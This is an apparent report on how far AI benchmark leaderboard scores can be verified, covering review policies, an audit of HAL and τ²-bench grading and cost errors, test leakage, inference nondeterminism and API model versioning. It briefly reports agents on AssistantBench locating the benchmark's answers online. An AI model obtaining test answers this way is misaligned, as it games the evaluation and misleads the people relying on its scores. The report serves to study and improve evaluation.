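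ProteinShake, a smaller benchmark for models of protein structure, relies on outside peer review because its maintainers cannot review every entry in detail. ProteinShake's *Leaderboard submission* limits entries to results that a journal or conference has already reviewed. The maintainers strongly prefer a link to the code but do not require one. Experts therefore examine each result before it is listed, without adding work for the maintainers. But those experts may judge the method and the argument without running anything, so the published number may still be unverified.

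### Labels for different degrees of checking

Leaderboard organizers can accept entries with different amounts of evidence and label each entry to show how much evidence supports it.

Hugging Face uses "community" and "verified" labels for submitted results. The verified badge shows only where the evaluation ran. If the evaluation sent its questions to an outside API, the badge would not show which model answered them.

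AgentFairBench has several levels of verification, which Morla and colleagues describe as levels that "guarantee different things and look different". The leaderboard separates self-reported scores from those backed by replayed traces and from reruns on a private part of the test. Each level leaves something open:

| Level | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Someone has put their name to the score | Errors, invented results and selective reporting |
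| Replayed traces | The score follows from the recorded answers | Whether the named model gave those answers |
| Rerun on private tasks | The model still does well on tasks the submitter has not seen | Whether an API served the same model as before |

When tasks are private, readers have to trust the organisers not to change them to suit a favoured model. AgentFairBench publishes a commitment to the private set, which lets a third party audit the set without seeing it. It also includes a canary, a distinctive marker that helps detect whether a model has trained on the benchmark.

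Even genuine traces can be too vague to identify a model. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their traces record only a model tier, not the exact version. Replaying them would reproduce the published statistics but would not identify the version.

ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract visual puzzles, keeps some puzzles private and tests models on them itself to produce the scores it calls verified. To test a model behind an API, however, it has to send those puzzles to the provider's servers.

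### How strict should review be?

Light review keeps a leaderboard open to people with little money. The contributor to the Vietnamese benchmark had results with no apparent problems for eight Vietnamese models, but could not afford to repeat the doubtful runs. Requiring submitters to pay for a full rerun of every challenged submission would favour large companies. If the maintainers paid instead, they would need a computing budget for what is volunteer work.

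The cost of rerunning a submission depends on the benchmark. Morla and colleagues put a full run of AgentFairBench's public tasks, 1,080 calls, at about $2.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a price at which the organisers could rerun every submission. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that larger agent benchmarks, such as the full SWE-bench with its 2,294 tasks, cost thousands of dollars per model. Few volunteer projects could pay that for each new entry.

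Strict rules can also discourage honesty. MTEB's zero-shot score falls with each benchmark dataset that a developer admits to having used:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training) / (all datasets in the benchmark)

A model trained on 2 of a benchmark's 40 datasets would have a zero-shot score of 0.95. At first the leaderboard showed only models with a perfect zero-shot score and models whose training data were unknown. It therefore hid a model if its developer admitted to training on even one of the datasets, but still showed models whose developers declared nothing. According to Chung and colleagues, community members objected that this penalised transparency, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

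In that debate, orionw (2025) saw the leaderboard's popularity as a chance to change how developers behave, but conceded that readers might be confused not to find OpenAI there. One suggestion was to let companies certify that they had not trained on the benchmark, without releasing their data. This would keep companies with secret training data on the leaderboard, but would give reviewers another statement they could not check.

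The main argument for strict review is that errors are common and hard to see in a finished table. Few readers will spend an afternoon working out why two reports conflict, and one rerun before publication could save many people that work. The maintainers of MTEB-BR, a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark built on the mteb package, rerun every submission in full before adding its scores, which is practical because the benchmark is small. Submitters send the model's identifier, the result files for the 21 tasks and the command they used.

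MLPerf, which compares how fast computer systems train and run AI models, divides the work of reviewing results among the competitors. It publishes reference implementations, and companies inspect one another's code and logs before the results are published. They can object to an entry, and the rules provide for audits. Rivals make good reviewers because they have the expertise, the equipment and a commercial reason to find mistakes. This arrangement would be hard to copy on MTEB, where many submitters are small teams without spare hardware.

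Rerunning a random sample of tasks takes much less work than rerunning all of them. If a submitter has falsified 50 of 500 task results, a reviewer who reruns 20 tasks chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one falsified result. A sample this small works well if the model gives the same answer every time. If an agent sometimes fails a task it has solved before, one mismatch is weak evidence of falsification, and the reviewer needs a larger sample or several attempts at each task.

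Even a complete rerun depends on the trust assumption when the model is served through an API. MTEB-BR accepts an API product name in place of a link to downloadable weights.

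## Do scores need checking when the leaderboard runs the tests itself?

Organisers who run every test themselves avoid two of the problems with submitted results. Submitters can't report only their best runs, because they no longer produce the numbers. Every model also goes through the same evaluation code, so differences between teams' software can't cause a gap between two rows. But an error in that shared code can affect every row, and readers usually have no second set of results to compare with.

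The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by a team at Princeton University, runs the tests itself. Its shared software starts each agent, logs every call to a model, grades the outcome and updates the public table. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 single-task runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service and cost about $40,000. The paper also found that, before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL reaches its models through APIs, so the trust assumption applies to its scores too.

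The Open LLM Leaderboard was an earlier example, for open-weight language models. It ran an evaluation package from the non-profit lab EleutherAI on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. Hugging Face says the leaderboard has evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023, and now lists the project as archived.

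The Open LLM Leaderboard's maths test shows how an error in shared code can hurt some models more than others. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why a model's maths results differed so much between its base and instruction-trained versions, and quoted a Reddit comment that the raw answers were correct but the leaderboard had counted them all as invalid. The leaderboard's team replied that instruction-trained models did not follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. That may be a fault in the model, but readers would not expect a maths score to depend on layout. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) later described the maths evaluation as broken and announced new results for 3,751 models, using a better answer checker. A month later, in March 2025, burtenshaw declared the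 leaderboard "completed, retired, dead".

### Errors that HAL's organisers and others found

Kapoor and colleagues describe several ways HAL's own scores can be wrong. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. If an agent hits the limit and neither retries nor reports the problem, the software marks its answer wrong. HAL ran most combinations only once because of the cost, so it could not estimate how much a score would vary by chance. On HAL's page for *TAU-bench Airline*, a customer-service benchmark, all 26 rows had a tick showing that the HAL team had reproduced the result, and each listed a single run.

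The team also found a leak in code it had taken from the benchmark's official repository. One agent design, Few Shot, received example conversations in its prompt. The file of examples contained tasks from the test, so the agent had seen some of the questions in advance. The team had spent about $1,000 on these runs when it found the leak with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search agents' logs. The team removed the results in December 2025.

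In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for similar leaks in nine HAL configurations, each a benchmark with the agents that HAL ran on it. They searched for tasks, answers or hidden tests that had ended up in prompts, examples or the evaluator's inputs, and confirmed leaks in four configurations. The leaks in AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline were in the current code, and the one in USACO was in an older version. The evidence was often hard to judge. When two of the researchers first assessed each configuration separately, they agreed about incidents in only four of the nine. The team did not measure how far the leaks had changed any score.

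Grading can be too strict as well. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. To allow for small variations, its creators ran each task three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is:

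m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Suppose the three runs gave 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818. Then s would be 0.003, and the grader would accept anything from about 0.800 to 0.830. If all three runs gave exactly 0.815, s would be zero and the grader would accept only that number, so an agent whose software rounded the last digit differently would fail.

Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the HAL team, reported this problem and several others in late 2025, including task instructions with more than one valid reading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the maintainers accepted answers to eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth whose dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5, running in the Claude Code scaffold, from 78% to 95%. The maintainers say the flaws were much less apparent when the team built the benchmark and the best agents scored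 about 20%. On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, only this top entry has a manually checked score beside the automatic one. Other agents may have lost points on the same tasks, so the 95% is not comparable with the scores below it.

### How half of one agent's episodes went ungraded

Liu audited the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards from published files, without running any agent. The main case comes from TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL had tested nine models under two agent designs: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's own all-purpose agent. Liu looked at the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. In HAL's published results for these tasks, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded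 that an all-purpose agent does much worse than a specialised one.

Liu traced the gap to the way conversations ended:

1. TAU-bench grades an episode (one attempt at one task) only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker.
2. Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits.
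3. The simulated customer usually does not answer that message with the stop marker, so the episode never formally ends.
4. The grader does not run, and HAL's software stores a reward of zero, the same value as for a failed task.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of Generalist's. Generalist's ungraded episodes stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so running out of time does not explain the gap.

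Liu then replayed the agent's own actions from the ungraded episodes in the version of the benchmark that HAL had used, and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. So in every 100 episodes, HAL had recorded about 70 failures, and roughly 13 of them met the benchmark's standard for success. Tool-Calling's accuracy hardly changed, and the 13-point gap closed to a tie. The correction was much larger for some models than for others:

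| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded | Tool-Calling, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, though often by only a few points. Each of its figures comes from 40 to 82 episodes, too few to show whether such small differences are real.

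The tie also depends on a lenient scoring rule. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database. TAU-bench passes these whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. Liu points out that the same rule applied to Tool-Calling, which makes the comparison fair. But tasks that require a change to the database are better evidence of how many Generalist really solved. On those, its accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 ungraded episodes that passed such tasks, and the agent had made the required change itself in all of them.

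### Actions, costs and re-grades

Another error let Liu tell which episodes had reached the grader. To check the final state of the database, TAU-bench resets the data and runs the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. That environment adds every action to a single list, which HAL stored as the agent's actions. If the reference solution appeared in the list without matching calls in the agent's own log, the grader had run.

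The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public records for the airline benchmark. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution under its name. Anyone who counted an agent's steps from these files, or trained a new model on them, would have included the grader's correct actions along with the agent's own. Deleting the last few actions from each record does not fully solve this, because in some records the agent's closing message comes after the grader's actions.

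HAL's costs were wrong for a different reason. When an agent calls a model, the request passes through a wrapper library and then the provider's client library. HAL's logging tool recorded both steps, each with the full token count for the same response, and HAL added the two counts together. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 showed double the true cost. For example, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort with Tool-Calling at $149.98, while the calls had cost $74.99. Either price is believable for fifty tasks, and the row had a tick for a reproduced result.

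HAL's cost error depended on the scaffold and the provider. On SciCode, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two were listed at about twice their real cost. HAL plots accuracy against cost so that readers can find good value. The error moved some agents on that plot and left others in place, whereas doubling every cost would have kept the agents in the same order.

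The problems with τ²-bench arose when people graded old results again. Its leaderboard keeps submissions for a long time, while its grading code changes. To keep scores comparable, users can apply the new code to saved trajectories. Liu did this with four versions of the evaluator and found that the effect depended on the subject area:

- In banking, the maintainers had announced a correction to the grading and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. The correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
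- In airline tasks, a new release had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. The release notes listed the changes but did not warn about comparability. The new criteria changed the result of 77 out of 800 saved episodes, some from pass to fail and some the other way, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
- In telecom tasks, the software failed to recognise four files from a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. It rebuilt the test environment without some of the necessary tools, so many of the replayed actions had no effect. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still finished with an ordinary-looking score.

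The telecom scores are wrong, but the banking and airline changes came from deliberate revisions to the tests, and those new scores may well be better. They are misleading only when a table mixes them with old ones.

### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own files and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team says that some costs are too high, by amounts that differ between rows, and that it has not recalculated them. It describes Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and tells people who use the trajectories to remove the reference solution first.

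The scores, costs and archived files did not change. By then the team had stopped adding models to HAL, and HAL's code repository had been read-only since July. Liu says the maintainers responded quickly and fully, but points out that a note on a web page does not reach someone who downloaded the files earlier. Liu therefore suggests that archives include a machine-readable list of known errors, with the affected records and the rule for correcting them. As of 3 November, the maintainers of the two customer-service benchmarks had not replied to Liu's reports. An outside contributor had written a fix for the telecom error, but nobody had merged it.

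### Why outsiders could find the errors

None of these errors was visible in the scores, since an accuracy of 0.30 and a cost of $149.98 both look normal. Rerunning HAL's code would not have helped much, because Generalist would have ended its conversations the same way and the grader would have skipped them again. To find the errors, Liu needed the logs of model calls, which showed that two entries shared one response, and the agent's tool calls, which showed which recorded actions belonged to the grader.

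HAL publishes these records as 380 encrypted archives, with a script that anyone can use to decrypt them. HAL encrypts them to keep automated scrapers from collecting the test material. Liu's audit took a few days and required no spending on model calls, whereas HAL's original runs cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Open files also let people check the audit. Liu's first version counted an episode as graded only if the reference solution came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes where the solution was in the middle. Liu corrected the figures in November and released the scripts behind them. Liu also reran the grader on all 1,951 graded records and got the recorded reward every time.

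Two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common such errors are. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because many agent benchmarks grade only at the end of an episode and log calls at several layers. That seems plausible, but HAL and τ²-bench are unusually open. A leaderboard that publishes only scores could have the same errors, and outsiders couldn't find them.

### Four checks for evaluation code

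Liu proposes four checks that leaderboards could add with a few lines of code each:

- Report the share of episodes that reached the grader. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known that something was wrong with Generalist's score.
- Count each model response once when adding up costs, and print the ratio between the total over all log entries and the total over top-level calls only. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
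- Label every recorded action with its source, which may be the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Name the version of the evaluator and of the task data behind every score. After a re-grade, publish the changes task by task, and have the program stop if too many replayed actions give a different response from the original.

τ²-bench already does part of the last one. It published before-and-after tables for the banking correction, and since version 2.0.0 it has kept old and new results on separate tabs.

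These checks would have exposed the errors in Liu's audit, but they would have missed the leaked examples in Few Shot and the narrow ranges in CORE-Bench. In both cases the grader could run on every episode, with correct labels and a known version, and still give a misleading score, so someone also has to read what the agents did. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent had located the benchmark's answers online, on Hugging Face or in a paper. They searched the logs with Docent and checked its accuracy by hand on three other kinds of behaviour. Between 87% and 100% of the episodes it flagged were real examples, but they did not measure how many it had missed.

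## What can a reviewer verify with open weights, and what with only an API?

Liu could find errors in HAL's scores without running a model, because HAL had published its files. Rerunning an evaluation requires access to the model, and what a reviewer can verify by doing so depends on who operates the model. The table compares a reviewer who has downloaded the weights with one who can only send requests to a provider.

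| What the reviewer wants to do | With open weights, on the reviewer's own machine | With only an API |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact weights | Yes, by revision or file hash | No, the reviewer has only a model name |
| Rerun the test | Yes, with known hardware and software | Yes, but on unknown hardware and software |
| Rerun it years later | Yes, with a saved copy and compatible software | Only while the provider still offers the model |
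| Inspect prompts and preprocessing | Yes, all of it | Only the part that runs before the request leaves |
| Test on new data | Yes | Yes, at the provider's prices |
| Keep test questions from the provider | Yes | No |
| Know the training data | Only if the developer discloses it | Only if the developer discloses it |

A reviewer who uses a hosted copy of an open-weight model can verify only what an API allows. Anyone can download the weights of NV-Embed-v2, but *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) also describes a hosted option, in which the customer sends text to NVIDIA and NVIDIA runs the model.

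### Fixing the exact weights

Changing even one number in a weights file changes the file's hash. A submitter can therefore publish the hash, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute it to check that they have the same version. The commit hash in an MTEB record identifies a whole set of files in the same way. A reviewer whose files match can run them to see whether they produce the reported score, although the match doesn't prove that the submitter ran those files.

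With only an API, a reviewer can't hash the weights and has only the model's name to identify it. The name may refer to a dated snapshot that the provider has promised not to change, or it may be an alias that the provider can point at newer versions. Special hardware could let a provider prove which weights it loaded, but only if the provider sets it up.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

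Even a reviewer with the right weights may not get the submitter's output. One reason is deliberate. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any token.

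At temperature zero the software picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. The answer still often varies between runs, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

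A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and the way it splits them affects rounding. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU handles together. Providers group many customers' requests into batches to save money, so other customers' requests can change the rounding in a reviewer's answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies this dependence on batch size as a primary reason most endpoints give varying output.

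Such tiny errors can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a recipe that "calls for sugar, flour, and", where one run continues with "eggs" and another with "butter". The two runs then generate every later word from different text.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning have many chances to diverge in this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on the AIME'24 maths competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the settings. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 questions, but it could easily change a model's rank on a leaderboard. With 32-bit numbers, the variation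 almost disappeared. A reviewer with the weights can choose the 32-bit format if they have the extra memory it needs, while an API customer has to accept whatever format the provider uses.

A run can be repeated exactly if the hardware stays the same. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a pipeline whose developers had tried to make every step repeatable. When they moved it to a different GPU model, with the same software and settings, the final labels matched for 742 of 776 items. Of the 650 items whose prompts were identical in both runs, 30 received different labels. Eleven days later, a second machine with the new GPU model reproduced every document, vector and judgment from the first machine. The developers concluded that the recorded configuration should include the GPU model and the software's scheduling settings. MTEB's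 results checklist requires neither, and for an API model the submitter usually would not know them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared local and API outputs from two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran the models on their own machines with greedy decoding and sent the same 100 chat queries to several services that hosted them. The outputs never matched exactly. Cai and colleagues think the likely causes are variation in GPU computation and differences between the services' software. Some hosts could also have altered the model, but a reviewer could not tell this from the mismatch alone.

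A reviewer who insisted on identical text would reject honest submissions. Scores can still match when the text differs, because two differently worded answers can both be right. A test that asks for a single letter also gives the output far fewer places to diverge than a chat reply of many words.

Closed models' output probabilities fluctuate too, even when the input stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the first token in its reply. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token. The values varied around a steady average. This variation arose before any token was sampled, so setting the temperature to zero would not have removed it.

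### Are MTEB reruns identical?

Chung and colleagues state that a rerun with the same versions of the dataset, the model and MTEB gives identical results on any machine. The findings about generated text do not directly contradict this, because MTEB mainly tests embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a vector without choosing any words, so a rounding error cannot change one word and, through it, the words that follow.

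But the vectors are not always identical. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) tested three embedding models in several number formats, and changing the format always shifted the vectors slightly. In the medical-device pipeline, the change of GPU altered every set of embeddings. The retrieved passages, and the prompts built from them, then differed for 126 of the 776 items. Some of these changes came from the text-recognition step, which had read 10 of 43 scanned documents differently.

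A small shift changes a ranking only when two passages are nearly tied. If their similarities to a query are 0.8312 and 0.8309, an error of 0.0005 could swap them, but it could not swap passages at 0.83 and 0.71. The score changes only if the swap moves a relevant passage, and a change in one query among hundreds has little effect on the average.

Sanchez and Dehnad reran NV-Embed-v2 on 1,000 questions that each require several linked passages. The share of those passages that appeared in the top five results was 69.55%, close to the published 69.7%. Leaving out the model's instruction lowered the score to 66.90%, a much bigger change than the gap between their score and the published one.

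So the claim of identical results is too strong even for embeddings, unless "identical" means identical after rounding. It is still useful, because if an open-weight embedding model scores two points lower on a rerun, the cause is more likely a wrong prompt or another setup error than the GPU. For tasks that involve generated text, a reviewer has to allow for random variation in the scores.

### How far apart can two honest runs be?

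Suppose a language model gets 70% on a test of 500 questions, and treat every answer as an independent draw with a 70% chance of being right. The standard error, which measures how far a single run typically falls from the model's long-run average, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.0 points. The submitter's run and the reviewer's run both vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. In 95% of cases, two honest runs will differ by no more than 1.96 times that, or about 5.7 points. A submitter who reported 70% and a reviewer who got 65% could easily have run the same model.

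These figures are upper limits for a fixed set of questions. In practice a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, and neither kind adds any variation between runs. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i, and p̄ is the average of these chances over n questions, then

SE² = [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(pᵢ)] / n

The standard error shrinks as the questions differ more in difficulty for the model, because Var(pᵢ) grows. Suppose the model always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. Its average is still 70%, but the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and two runs should usually differ by no more than 2.8 points. If a model answers every question the same way each time, two runs should get the same score.

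The submitter's score often comes from a single run, which limits how much a reviewer can learn by repeating the test. If the model had the same chance of answering every question correctly, ten new runs would reduce the 95% limit from 5.7 points to 4.2. No number of new runs could bring it below 4.0, because the error in the original score would remain.

With a wide tolerance, reviewers also miss real problems. If the model behind an API got three points worse, a reviewer who objected only to gaps larger than 5.7 points would miss the change about four times in five.

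The formula assumes that the questions vary independently. A different prompt or a bug in the scoring code can affect many answers at once, so scores can vary much more than the formula predicts. Cai and colleagues ran Mistral-7B four times on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.5 and reported a mean of 35.96% and a standard deviation of 6.41 points. If they used the full test of 1,319 questions, independent variation would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 points. A lower-precision version of the model had a standard deviation of 0.00, which is just as hard to explain at that temperature. Something other than ordinary sampling probably affected these runs. A reviewer would do better to repeat the test a few times and compare answers question by question than to apply the formula to two totals.

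### Rerunning a test years later

If a developer deletes an open-weight model's page, anyone who kept a copy of the model can still run it and use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

The software used to evaluate a model is harder to preserve than its weights. In January 2025, *Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025) proposed a new filter for the MTEB leaderboard. In the discussion, lukemerrick, one of the developers of the Arctic Embed models, complained about how quickly the mteb package changed. The team could still easily run its own evaluations from the previous May, but every couple of months it had to start again "basically from zero" with the official scripts, even though the datasets and metrics had stayed the same. A reviewer who has the weights can still rerun an evaluation after such changes, but it takes longer.

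Once a provider retires an API model, the leaderboard can keep the old row, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The reference implementation still sends a correct request but gets no output from the model. If the provider instead redirects the old name to a newer model, the code runs and produces a score for the wrong model.

Some of these entries rank high. Voxell reports an average of 75.98 for Ingot-8B-R3 on MTEB's English benchmark and describes it as the best American-developed model on that benchmark. Voxell registered the model as API-only and credits one engineer with developing it. If the service closed, the model's result would be as hard to check as the result of any model withdrawn by a large company.

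A reader cannot tell from MTEB's model record whether an API model is still available. The fields that Chung and colleagues published in 2025 include a release date and the name of any superseding model, but not the date when an endpoint closed.

If a leaderboard saves an embedding model's vectors for every query and passage, a reviewer can still rebuild the rankings, fix a scoring error and compute new measures after the API endpoint is gone. Vectors for a million passages, each with 1,024 numbers in 32-bit format, take up about 4 gigabytes. The reviewer cannot use the saved vectors to test how the model handles new text, or to prove that the named model produced them. Providers commonly announce a retirement in advance, which gives a leaderboard time for a final rerun.

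### Prompts and preprocessing

With open weights, the reviewer can follow a text from the original file to the final score. Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB* shows how to set the batch size, shorten the vectors and turn normalisation on or off. If a score looks wrong, the reviewer can change one of these settings and run the test again.

Sanchez and Dehnad compared thirteen embedding models from eight makers. For most of the open-weight models, they tried several query formats and kept the best. Results for one of these models, Qwen3-VL, varied by 11.6 points depending on the format. They tested each API model in a single configuration, using the provider's documented labels for queries and documents. A reviewer can't see how the provider's servers process those labels.

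An API may also limit which settings a reviewer can change on a language model. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave customers only partial control over how a model's words are selected. A reviewer using one of these services may be unable to match the settings used for another model on the same leaderboard.

### New questions and secret questions

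With either kind of access, a reviewer can test a model on questions its developer has never seen. When MTEB launched RTEB, a benchmark for search in areas such as law and finance, Tom Aarsen of Hugging Face similarly advised a reader, "If you can, though: use your own tests" (InfoQ, 2025). A new set of questions adds random variation to the score, because it may happen to be easier or harder than the old one. For a new random sample of 500 questions, the full standard error of 2.0 points applies.

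Keeping the test questions secret is harder with an API. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), RTEB combines public datasets with private ones that only MTEB's maintainers can access. The maintainers run the private tests themselves, and they can run an open-weight model on a machine with no internet connection. To test a model through an API, they have to send every query and passage to the provider.

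The provider doesn't receive the list of correct matches, but it could work out many of them from the texts. Its terms of service may forbid it from keeping customers' data or training on it, but a reviewer can't confirm that it complies. Octen, a developer of embedding models, published a table with private RTEB scores for models from Voyage, Google, Cohere and OpenAI. For the models available only through an API, the test texts must have passed through the providers' servers.

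RTEB's private tests also drew a complaint from Octen that some participants had access to the datasets while others did not. Octen reports that core members of MTEB acknowledged the problem. Octen has a stake in this, because in its table its 8B model led on the public datasets with 0.795 but lost to voyage-3-large on the private ones, 0.816 to 0.828. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* now carries a notice that the maintainers have temporarily removed the "Private" column. The code change that removed it also took the private tasks out of the ranking.

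The private scores were hard to interpret anyway. All 18 models with both scores in Octen's table did better on the private datasets than on the public ones, so the private datasets were probably easier. Hugging Face had suggested that a large drop from public to private datasets would be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model was too closely adapted to the public tests, but a reader would instead have to look for models that gained less than others.

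### Training data

A reviewer can't tell from the weights what data the developer trained the model on, because the file contains only numbers and no list of training texts. Some developers publish their training data, but to confirm that the list is complete, a reviewer would have to train the model again. For both open-weight and API models, MTEB therefore relies on the submitter to declare the training data.

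MTEB's zero-shot score is the share of the benchmark's datasets that the developer has not declared as training data. The open-weight model e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on the second version of the English benchmark, which corresponds to two declared datasets among 41 tasks. Voxell declares five datasets for its API-only model, which would give about 88% if each matches one task. The score is calculated the same way for both models, and leaving a benchmark dataset out of either declaration would raise it.

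A high score is a good sign under MTEB's formula and throughout Hugging Face's announcement, except in one footnote. The footnote could mislead readers because it defines the score the opposite way, as the share of the evaluation set that the developer admits to having trained on. By that definition, e5-mistral's 95% would mean that it had trained on nearly the whole benchmark.

The leaderboard's first filter penalised honest disclosure. It kept models with unknown training data and marked them with a warning sign. In the discussion under x-tabdeveloping's proposal, orionw objected to showing these models at all, arguing that it would give companies a reason to keep their data secret. Enevoldsen feared that a stricter filter would leave too few models on most benchmarks and send readers to other leaderboards. Enevoldsen would still recommend Cohere's or OpenAI's models to a friend, even though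 their training data is undisclosed, but probably not a model trained on the benchmark's own training sets. The display that later replaced the filter still depends on declarations of training data.

A reviewer who doubts a declaration can test the model on material written after its release. If the reviewer has the weights, the model cannot have learned from that material, because the file has not changed since release. The provider of an API model may have updated it since then, possibly with training data that includes the new material.

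## Why might an API serve a different model from the one named?

An update to the weights is only one reason why an API model may differ from the one that earned a published score. People use the phrase "the same model" in at least four senses:

- Same name: the customer sends requests to the same model name.
- Same weights: the provider's servers load the same trained parameters.
- Same precision and serving software: the servers store the weights with the same number of bits and run them with the same programs.
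- Same surrounding system: the provider keeps the same safety filters, tools, default settings and system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message).

A leaderboard prints the model's name, which has no effect on the answers. A provider can change any of the other three, which do affect the answers, without changing the name.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each token can change. Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A reviewer can therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the submitter saw, even if the weights are the same.

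### Aliases and dated snapshots

OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five updates to it between 28 May and 24 November 2026. A leaderboard that tested chat-latest in early June could still show that score in December, after OpenAI had replaced the model behind the name four times. OpenAI offers this name for trying out improvements and recommends others for finished products.

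Some aliases look like ordinary model names. In January 2026 OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, at a version from December, and told customers who needed the older version to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. A submitter who had recorded the dated name could have repeated an earlier test, but rerunning the same code with gpt-realtime-mini would have tested the new version.

Google sorts its Gemini names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says that stable models "usually don't change", and that a "latest" alias switches to each new release after customers get two weeks' notice by email. Someone who only reads a leaderboard won't see that notice. Google Cloud also offers aliases that update automatically to the newest stable version. In its list, gemini-2.5-pro is both an alias and the name of the version it points to, so readers can't tell from the name alone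 whether a submitter meant to fix the version.

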